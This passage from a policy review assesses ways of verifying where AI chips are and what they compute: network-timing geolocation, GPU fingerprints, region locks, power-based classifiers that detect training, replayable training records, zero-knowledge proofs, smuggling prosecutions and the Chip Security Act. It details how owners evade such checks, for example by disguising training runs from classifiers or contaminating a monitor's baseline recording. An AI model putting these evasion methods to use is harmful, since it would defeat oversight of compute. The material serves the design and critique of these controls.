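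CSET also compared the cost of timing with that of physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The ranking therefore looks solid, but the number of chips timing would catch in practice is harder to estimate. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling is very uncertain, because researchers know only about detected cases, and that the deterrent effect is unknowable.

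The study concludes that a timing system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help mainly by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. A lead might be a chip that replies from outside its intended area or stops replying. A sudden change in its reply time might also mean that someone has moved it, though a network change can have the same effect. BIS could then send inspectors to the places with the most suspicious results. CSET warns that timing has significant shortcomings, which it thinks other researchers have neglected.

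The method works only once a chip is installed and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. A smuggled chip would never respond to a landmark if its new owner kept it offline, so investigators would have to work out which unresponsive chips had been smuggled and which were broken, in storage or waiting for installation.

A chip's failure to respond is informative only if someone knows where the chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for this throughout the chip's life, even if it is resold several times. It also recommends that an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald would leave this to manufacturers such as Nvidia. Manufacturers could start sooner, but they would be collecting evidence against their own customers, so CSET's arrangement looks safer. CSET's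 proposal to let companies try their own methods before BIS mandates one also seems sensible, given that so few tests have been published.

### Tests on real chips

The only reported trial of signed replies from H100s is poorly documented. Transformer describes a successful demonstration that used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Neither source gives the number of chips or the error in their estimated positions. The trial suggests that regulators could rent landmarks instead of building them, but it provides little evidence of how precisely the method locates chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia has started requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run Nvidia's own verification software.

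Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs from cloud companies and checked whether the machines were where the companies said. In the first test, they timed signals from a machine supposedly in Sofia to 30 public landmarks. The smallest circle to which the timings narrowed its location had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, including New York and Singapore, but not Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia.

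Sending signals in the other direction, from many measuring devices around the world to the rented machine, gave much better results. For a B200, measurements from 168 devices gave a position within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within 79 km of it if signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, or about 119 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. For a V100, an older chip with no measuring device as close, the estimated position was within 270 km of the declared site. Both tests ruled out all 11 false locations.

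Alpay and Alpay discarded one device in the B200 test because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered position, so it was presumably somewhere else. One error among 169 is easy to spot, but an attacker who controlled several landmarks near a smuggled chip could do more damage. A regulator would therefore need landmarks whose positions were certain.

These tests involved cooperative companies and timed replies from the host computer, not the GPU. A smuggler could put an ordinary computer in Sofia to answer the signals and keep the GPU elsewhere. Signed replies prevent this as long as the private key stays inside the GPU, because the computer in Sofia would have to forward each challenge to the distant GPU and wait for the signature, which would lengthen the round-trip time.

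### Recognising a chip without its key

But if the smuggler can extract the key, a computer in the permitted country can sign replies for a chip that is no longer there. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes recognising each chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a key.

The test makes the processing units of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. The regulator records fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, then sends one of those seeds later and compares the result with the recorded fingerprint. Using each seed only once stops the owner from replaying an old answer.

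Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200s. They ran each chip ten times with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total, and used eight of every ten runs for registration and two for testing. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%), which the paper's abstract reports as "up to 100%" accuracy.

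The figure covers identifying one of 24 known chips, and the test did not involve locating them. A regulator would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, so two would be much more likely to look alike. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to check whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and temperature changes, and whether an attacker could simulate them.

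The fingerprint also takes much longer to run than the signal takes to travel. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark would have to subtract from the total time before calculating the distance. If an owner made the chip run 1% faster than expected, the landmark would subtract 29 ms too much, enough to hide 2,900 km at the fibre speed. To locate a chip within 100 km, the landmark would need to know the running time to within 1 ms, or about 0.03%. Tee and Happel recognise that overclocking or better code could give an attacker such a margin. For now, fingerprints look more useful for recognising a chip during an inspection than for timing its replies.

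Alpay and Alpay also tested a fingerprint based on how long each part of a GPU takes to read from memory. It stayed almost unchanged through six hours of heavy use and always distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000. Those are different products, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. They argue that combining this fingerprint with network timing would stop a nearby computer from answering on behalf of a distant GPU. That seems too optimistic, because the nearby computer could answer the timed signal itself and forward the fingerprint request to the GPU. Forwarding would add only a fraction of a second, while a full scan of a B200 with a related test took about 2.5 seconds.

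### From reporting to region locks

With a region lock, a chip runs only if it has recently confirmed its location. Brass and Aarne compare this to printer cartridges that work only in one region. They also suggest a milder version that slows the connections between chips until the owner explains the problem. Either version could work like an offline licence, with a landmark signing a permit for the next week if the chip replies fast enough.

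The lock must not rely on a measurement that the owner can change. Brass and Aarne warn that an owner could feed false GPS signals to a chip whose lock used GPS. If the chip instead timed signals to and from landmarks, the owner could slow its clock to make every landmark seem closer. The landmark should therefore do the timing, or the chip's clock would need the same protection as its key.

Locks also make errors more serious. If a lawful chip replies too slowly, an investigator might contact its owner under a reporting system, but a lock could shut down the data centre. Repeated attempts would help if the delays were random, since a chip with a 50% failure rate would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. But a roundabout network route slows every reply, so the same data centre would keep failing until someone improved the route or put a landmark nearby. Until regulators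 know how often this happens, reporting is the safer use of the technology. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), the Chip Security Act is moving through Congress as part of the annual defence bill. It would require location verification but, as Transformer notes, not a kill switch.

Both reports and locks can work without revealing exactly where a chip is. If the permitted area extends 1,000 km from a landmark, a chip 50 km away could reply in 0.5 ms at the fibre speed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could delay its reply, here by up to 9.5 ms, so that the timing would show only that it was somewhere in the area. Alternatively, a trusted component in the chip could make the measurement and sign only the statement that the chip is in a permitted area. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, includes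 zero-knowledge proofs that would show that a device is inside an approved zone without giving its coordinates.

### Who is using the chip, and for what

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, says the software would not let anyone see which models a chip is training or what data it is processing. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also means the checks would not detect forbidden work.

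People can use AI chips remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The example shows that a chip's location is a poor guide to who benefits from its work, but it doesn't support the article's broader claim that tracking chips is infeasible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for organisations that can't import the chips.

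Better landmarks would not close this gap, because the chip is where it should be. Avellar and Grunewald suggest examining the customers instead. Exporters would investigate who owns the companies they sell to, and auditors would check how much computing each cloud provider supplies to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as medium in effectiveness. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, which of these checks comes closest to examining what the chip is doing.

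## Tests of methods that check what a workload does

Researchers have built and tested several ways of checking what a chip is computing. Some infer the type of workload from the chip's power use, some rerun parts of the workload, and others prove mathematically that the chip did what its owner says. In general, the methods that reveal more about a workload either slow it down more or have only handled smaller models.

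### Inferring the workload from power and activity

A classifier can estimate what a chip is doing from signs such as power use and memory traffic, without reading the program. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. The result comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), and *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the labelled jobs as AI training jobs. The classifiers therefore probably distinguished one kind of neural network from another, not training from other work, although Ansari cites the figure as the accuracy of identifying AI training. The cluster's users also had no reason to disguise their work.

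Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could recognise training when the owner tries to hide it. The classifier reads nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, all of which Nvidia chips already provide. In 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

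Rahman and Tajdari then alternated for five rounds between inventing disguises for training runs and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a probability below 30% that training was happening. Tactics like this escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of these tactics, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of runs that used a tactic it hadn't seen. When the disguised training used several GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of runs. Disguise is difficult partly because the extra computation in training uses energy, and that energy use can't be completely hidden.

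These results assume that the owner can't alter the counters or replay old readings, and preventing that would require new protection in the hardware. An inspector could instead clamp a probe around the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one H200. From five seconds of current measurements, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen.

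The disguise that was hardest to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The chip trained in short bursts between long stretches of serving, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. However, updating the weights briefly lowers the chip's power draw, and a rule that looked for this dip raised detection to at least 98%. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

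Both classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a method that instead learns what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else. On one H200 running a small model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

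The method also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. An owner could secretly train a model while the inspector makes the recording, so that later training looks normal. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of training. The monitor raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspector, and it still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

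Measuring the power of a whole data centre would be easier than fitting a probe to every chip. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An owner could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations by varying the work in each step, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87% of such runs. Small training experiments suggested that this disguise would require 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

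Nobody has tried this meter on a real data centre, where other programs with a similar rhythm could trigger it falsely. It might also miss training methods that don't synchronise the chips. A classifier that only recognises training can't identify which model the chips are training or measure how much computing has already gone into it.

### Records that an inspector can replay

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and others proposed in 2021, can link a training run to a particular model. The trainer saves versions of the model during training, and a verifier reruns some of the intervals between them, starting with those where the weights changed most. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for regulation. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, and the developer would keep a transcript of the training that led to it. Inspectors would check that the training described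 in the transcript produced the snapshot, and would track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a large unmonitored cluster.

Rerunning the same training rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer may be able to hide changes within that tolerance.

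In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) eliminated the differences by fixing the order of every addition. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can rerun any step of the training on an ordinary computer and get the same result, bit for bit. The run used 48 H100s for about a month and cost about five times as much as training with standard software. By the usual rule of thumb, it took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/2,600 of the European threshold.

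Much of this overhead comes from making different kinds of hardware produce matching results. An inspector who uses the same chips as the developer may not need to do this. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making training exactly repeatable on the same hardware slowed a 7-billion-weight model by only 1.6% to 8.2%.

Rerunning every step would require at least as much computing as the original training, so most systems check a sample. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the trainer seals a record of each fine-tuning step with a hash before the auditor chooses which steps to rerun. If the auditor picks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is only 23% when 5 steps are false and 41% when 10 are.

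Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual reported values. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, this group included 9 of 15 steps where they had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, but only 1 of 15 steps where they had skipped the adjustment. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped adjustments. The researchers knew which steps were false when they set the sample sizes, and a real auditor would not know this.

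The number of steps an auditor needs to check depends on the policy. A developer who wants to conceal a large part of a training run has to falsify many steps, so a modest sample should expose it. But a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Donaghy and colleagues argue that sampling could miss this, so they made every step open to replay.

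The system with the least overhead of these checks training as it happens. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that signs a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at each step and reruns 1% of the steps. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. The software runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter the part that signs the record, which they protect by scrambling its code. This may be adequate for their first application, a public leaderboard of research models. A developer hiding a forbidden training run would have much more reason to reverse-engineer the code, so the signing part would be safer on a guarantee processor.

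An accurate record can still describe harmful training, and it covers only the run the owner chose to record. Replay also exposes secrets, since the auditor in ReplayAudit sees the model and its data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic and rerunning random samples on computers isolated from all networks. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way for a data centre to show, without revealing what else it is doing, that it is not training a frontier model. The method relies on a property that serving workloads naturally have but that, according to the paper, frontier training cannot have.

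### Confidential computing and claims about answers

Confidential computing runs a model inside a trusted execution environment. It could support attested evaluations, which are private tests like those proposed for flexHEGs. These tests reveal much less than a replay, but the evaluator has to trust the chip.

The loss of speed can be small. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a system that answers queries on H100s in this mode and occasionally checks the work with a zero-knowledge proof. In simulations, it achieved 99% of an ordinary service's throughput and added $0.07 to the cost of each query. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that hardware attestation is already available, but that the H100's declared protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This gap is serious for an evaluator because the developer may have the chip in its own building.

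Model size also limits these tests. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the weights alone need 15 chips, while a typical server has eight. When Nvidia's protected environment still worked only within one server, an evaluator would have had to compress the weights to about one byte each to fit such a model, leaving little memory for running the test. The environment was far too small for large training runs. Newer chips such as the GB200 also support confidential computing, but support in each chip doesn't establish that a protected job can run across many servers.

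Sometimes a customer or regulator only wants to know whether a company used the model it claims, since the company could save money by answering some queries with a smaller one. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) shows that methods for hiding a customer's query from the company can also verify which model it used, which requires processing a few extra tokens.

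*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a different method, in which the company hashes all the intermediate values in the calculation, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network for the customer to check. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the hashing took 5.8 milliseconds and the customer's check took 12 milliseconds. A full zero-knowledge proof for the same model, made with a system called zkLLM, took 388 seconds. The faster method provides weaker evidence, because the check might miss a change to a small part of the calculation.

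### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and training

A zero-knowledge proof covers the whole stated computation without revealing the weights or data, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the chip. The team that built ReplayAudit has also compared the available systems, in Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Most systems for large models work roughly like this:

1. The prover rewrites the model's calculations as equations over whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime. It then commits to the weights and intermediate values by publishing short fingerprints of them.
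2. For matrix multiplications, the prover and verifier use a method called sumcheck. A claim about a sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, because each round uses a random number from the verifier to halve the number of terms. A sum of 8,192 terms therefore takes 13 rounds.
3. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.
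4. The verifier checks a few values against the fingerprints.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds or seconds, but making one takes far longer. zkLLM, zkAgent and a product from the company Attestable make proofs for a model's answers, and VeriLoRA makes them for steps of fine-tuning. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the finished model achieves a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, without proving the training steps. The times below come from Xia and colleagues' comparison, in which the systems used different hardware and levels of security.

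| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds |
| zkAgent | A generated text | GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds per token |
| Attestable | A generated text | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 seconds per token |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
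| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens, for the operations it covers | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

Attestable's figure is about 20 times better than zkLLM's, for a model more than twice as large. But as of August 2026, according to noze, the company had not said which proof system it used. Without that information, outsiders can't judge how hard it would be to make a false proof.

The VeriLoRA proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning steps. At that ratio, the 100,000 H100s in the earlier examples would need about 80 years to prove their month-long run. Separate steps could be proved in parallel, and *NanoZK* (2026) shows that the layers of one model can be too. The total work would stay the same, so finishing in a month would take 100 million chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a higher estimate, that proving a full training run takes about 500,000 times as much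 work as the training.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving takes so much computation. AI chips are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2,900 GB of memory in total, and fits on an 80 GB chip only because the system handles one layer at a time.

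Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise the more basic objection that existing systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. These systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes the rounding. The difference is acceptable for a single answer, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know exactly which operations produced a trained model.

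Their alternative is to prove only samples, using the chip's actual arithmetic. The developer would publish hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and many intermediate results, and taps would hash the traffic between servers. When an auditor picked a step, the developer would rerun it and prove in zero knowledge that the results matched the hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs.

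The estimate is encouraging, but nobody has built the system. The researchers expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for leading models. Like ReplayAudit, it would give only statistical confidence about unsampled steps.

### Formal proofs about programs

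Two working gates described earlier each have part of what a proof-gated AI chip would need. Necula and Lee's host checked formal proofs, but in software and only for small programs. El-Hadedy's hardware gate controlled the jobs of a real language model, but it checked for an authority's approval rather than a proof.

Some useful properties of accelerator code are simple to prove. Suppose a program multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, and each thread calculates the result for one row i and column j and writes it at position 8,192i + j. Both i and j run from 0 to 8,191, so the position is never higher than 67,108,863, the last one reserved for the results, and the program can't damage other data. No two threads write to the same position, so the program can't overwrite its own results either.

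Proving that the results are correct is harder, because the specification has to define how much rounding error is acceptable. Even a complete proof of correctness would not show whether the chip is training a model or serving one, since both use the same multiplication. To distinguish them, the specification would have to cover the larger program that controls what is multiplied and where the results are stored.

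Larger programs need longer proofs, and the case for proof-gating assumes that AI will make these easy to produce. Two results from 2026 support that assumption. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announces a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days.

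In 1996, by contrast, Necula and Lee's prover sometimes needed a programmer's help with a packet filter. The labour of writing proofs no longer looks like a good reason to dismiss proof-gating. Weeks of work by dozens of agents would be too much for each of a developer's frequent small updates, but most useful properties of programs are much shallower than these theorems, and an updated program could often reuse most of its old proof.

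Both projects had advantages that a chip regulator would lack. Both theorems already had human proofs, and mathematicians had long agreed on what they mean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the one-line claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. There is no comparable statement of what makes an AI workload dangerous. AI could suggest one, but a proof checker can't confirm that it matches what the regulator meant.

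A checker is good at finding faulty reasoning. Axiom Math reports that its work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. But a checker does not detect a badly chosen specification, such as the earlier rule that protected only the memory holding the weights. If proofs became easier to produce, such a specification would also be easier to exploit.

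## What smuggling, legislation and security failures show

The United States already restricts where AI chips may go, and smugglers keep getting around the rules. Their methods give some idea of how they might try to evade on-chip controls, although the best-documented cases involve chips without such controls.

### How many chips smugglers have diverted

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on public evidence, such as news reports of individual deals. Their estimate could be too high because sellers may exaggerate what they can supply, or too low because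 the most successful smugglers leave no public trace.

In 2025, Fortune quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of the company's latest systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. But on 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has good reason to play down smuggling, so his admission is strong evidence that it happens, but it doesn't indicate how much.

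### Two prosecutions

In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A headline on the technology site Wccftech, linked from *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China*, puts the alleged value at $2.5 billion and mentions fake servers. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes what appears to be the same case, in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another.

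At $35,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 chips, or half the median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024. The true number would be lower because part of a server's price covers other components.

A location check would have been the most useful of the four controls here. A dummy server can fool an inspector who compares labels with a list, but it can't sign a landmark's challenge. The real chips could sign it, but their replies from China might arrive too late to have come from the warehouse. If the buyers kept the chips offline, the landmark would get no reply. Either result would justify a closer inspection of the warehouse. Even without landmarks, inspectors could have tested a sample of the chips by having them sign a message on the spot.

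An offline licence would have worked only if the authority had already been suspicious. Until then, the company that officially owned the chips could have requested licences as a lawful customer and emailed them to China. A usage meter would have recorded ordinary use, and a formal proof about a program would have been just as valid in China as in the warehouse.

The Washington Examiner also describes a case, announced by the Justice Department on 25 March 2026, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is about $283,000 per chip, far above the usual price but close to what an eight-chip server might cost. The shipment may therefore have been 600 servers, which would contain about 4,800 chips.

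A location check could not have detected these chips in transit. Licences might have discouraged the plot by lowering the price a buyer would pay. A chip that stops working after 18 days is worth little to someone who can't renew its licence, though a buyer with a front company might be able to request renewals through it.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

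A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts large rentals of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This licence is an ordinary government permit, not a digital licence that a chip checks. Data centres that were already providing such computing have 90 days to obtain one.

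The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would need just over a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

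A customer could rent more by using several data centres, each below the threshold. The rule counts data centres together if their operators have networked them to work as one, but a customer could still run separate jobs at unconnected sites.

None of the four on-chip controls can identify the customer. A location check would show that the chip is where it is allowed to be. A usage meter could show how much computing the chip had done, but someone would have to match the readings to the cloud company's customer records. An authority could refuse an offline licence to a data centre with forbidden customers, but only after learning about them some other way. A content-level check would be useful if the law let Chinese companies rent chips to run existing models but not to train new ones, a distinction the American rule does not make.

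Checks on customers are therefore more relevant. Ansari thinks cloud companies could soon be ready to verify who owns a customer and what the customer wants the computing for. They could also track each customer's chip-hours without looking at its code or data. The main difficulty is that a customer refused by one company can split the work among several others, so the companies would need to share information.

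### The Chip Security Act

Congress has concentrated on smuggling. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, initially wanted both location checks and licences. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill directing regulators to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He proposed something similar, with licences that expire, in the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025).

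The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 May 2025 with Foster as a cosponsor, is about tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoids anything suggesting a mandatory kill switch and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft leaves throttling and remote monitoring to a later feasibility study.

The tracking requirement has become less specific. The August 2025 text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". By March 2026, the bill required only a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Regulators could meet this requirement without changing the chip.

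Options for checking a chip's location include inspections of data centres, attestations by companies and signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). "Attestation" here means a company's own statement about where its chips are, not a statement signed by the chip, so a company involved in smuggling could lie.

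Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March and criticises two features. One is that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" and doesn't require them to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can prepare for the visit, as the defendants with the dummy servers allegedly did. The other is the timetable:

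| Requirement | Deadline in the May 2025 bill | Deadline in the March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Exporters must report diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Government must assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |

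After the assessment, the Commerce Department would have two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, but it would not have to. If the Act passed in December 2026, chips might not need them until late 2030, or ever. Rehman also argues that the government should have to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, which the bill makes optional. This is convincing because location checks depend on such records.

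The committee approved the bill on 26 March, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would require $12 million in government spending from 2026 to 2031. This estimate doesn't include the cost to companies.

The bill's supporters then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposed amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, kept the one-year deadline for security mechanisms. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).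 In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the defence bill. Rehman described it on 18 November as still under negotiation, with the final text due in December.

### Is chip tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill on 3 March 2026. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warns that they could reduce trust in American chips abroad. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records that China had already complained in 2025 about alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in Nvidia's H20. The association, CCIA and other trade groups sent Congress a joint letter asking it to have the standards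 agency NIST evaluate the technology before making it compulsory.

Foster says Nvidia was more positive in private. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster recalled that the company's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

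This evidence is second-hand and comes from a sponsor of the bill, but it is plausible, because the trial on H100s described earlier needed little more than signed replies and rented servers. The industry has a stronger case when it calls the technology untested, because few results have been published. But that is a reason to test location checks before relying on them, and the March version of the bill would let regulators start with inspections.

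Some companies disagree with the trade groups. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from six companies that expected better verification to bring faster export approvals and higher sales. A seller that can show where its chips are may more easily get permission to export more.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, which *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes as a free service that shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the health of the machines and uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered the chips. It estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

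On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone, and the customers who chose to install it were presumably not smuggling chips.

Making the tool compulsory would help, but Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Signed statements from the chip reportedly work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If so, the tool would have to rely on other information for the H100s and H200s already in use, which the owner might be able to falsify.

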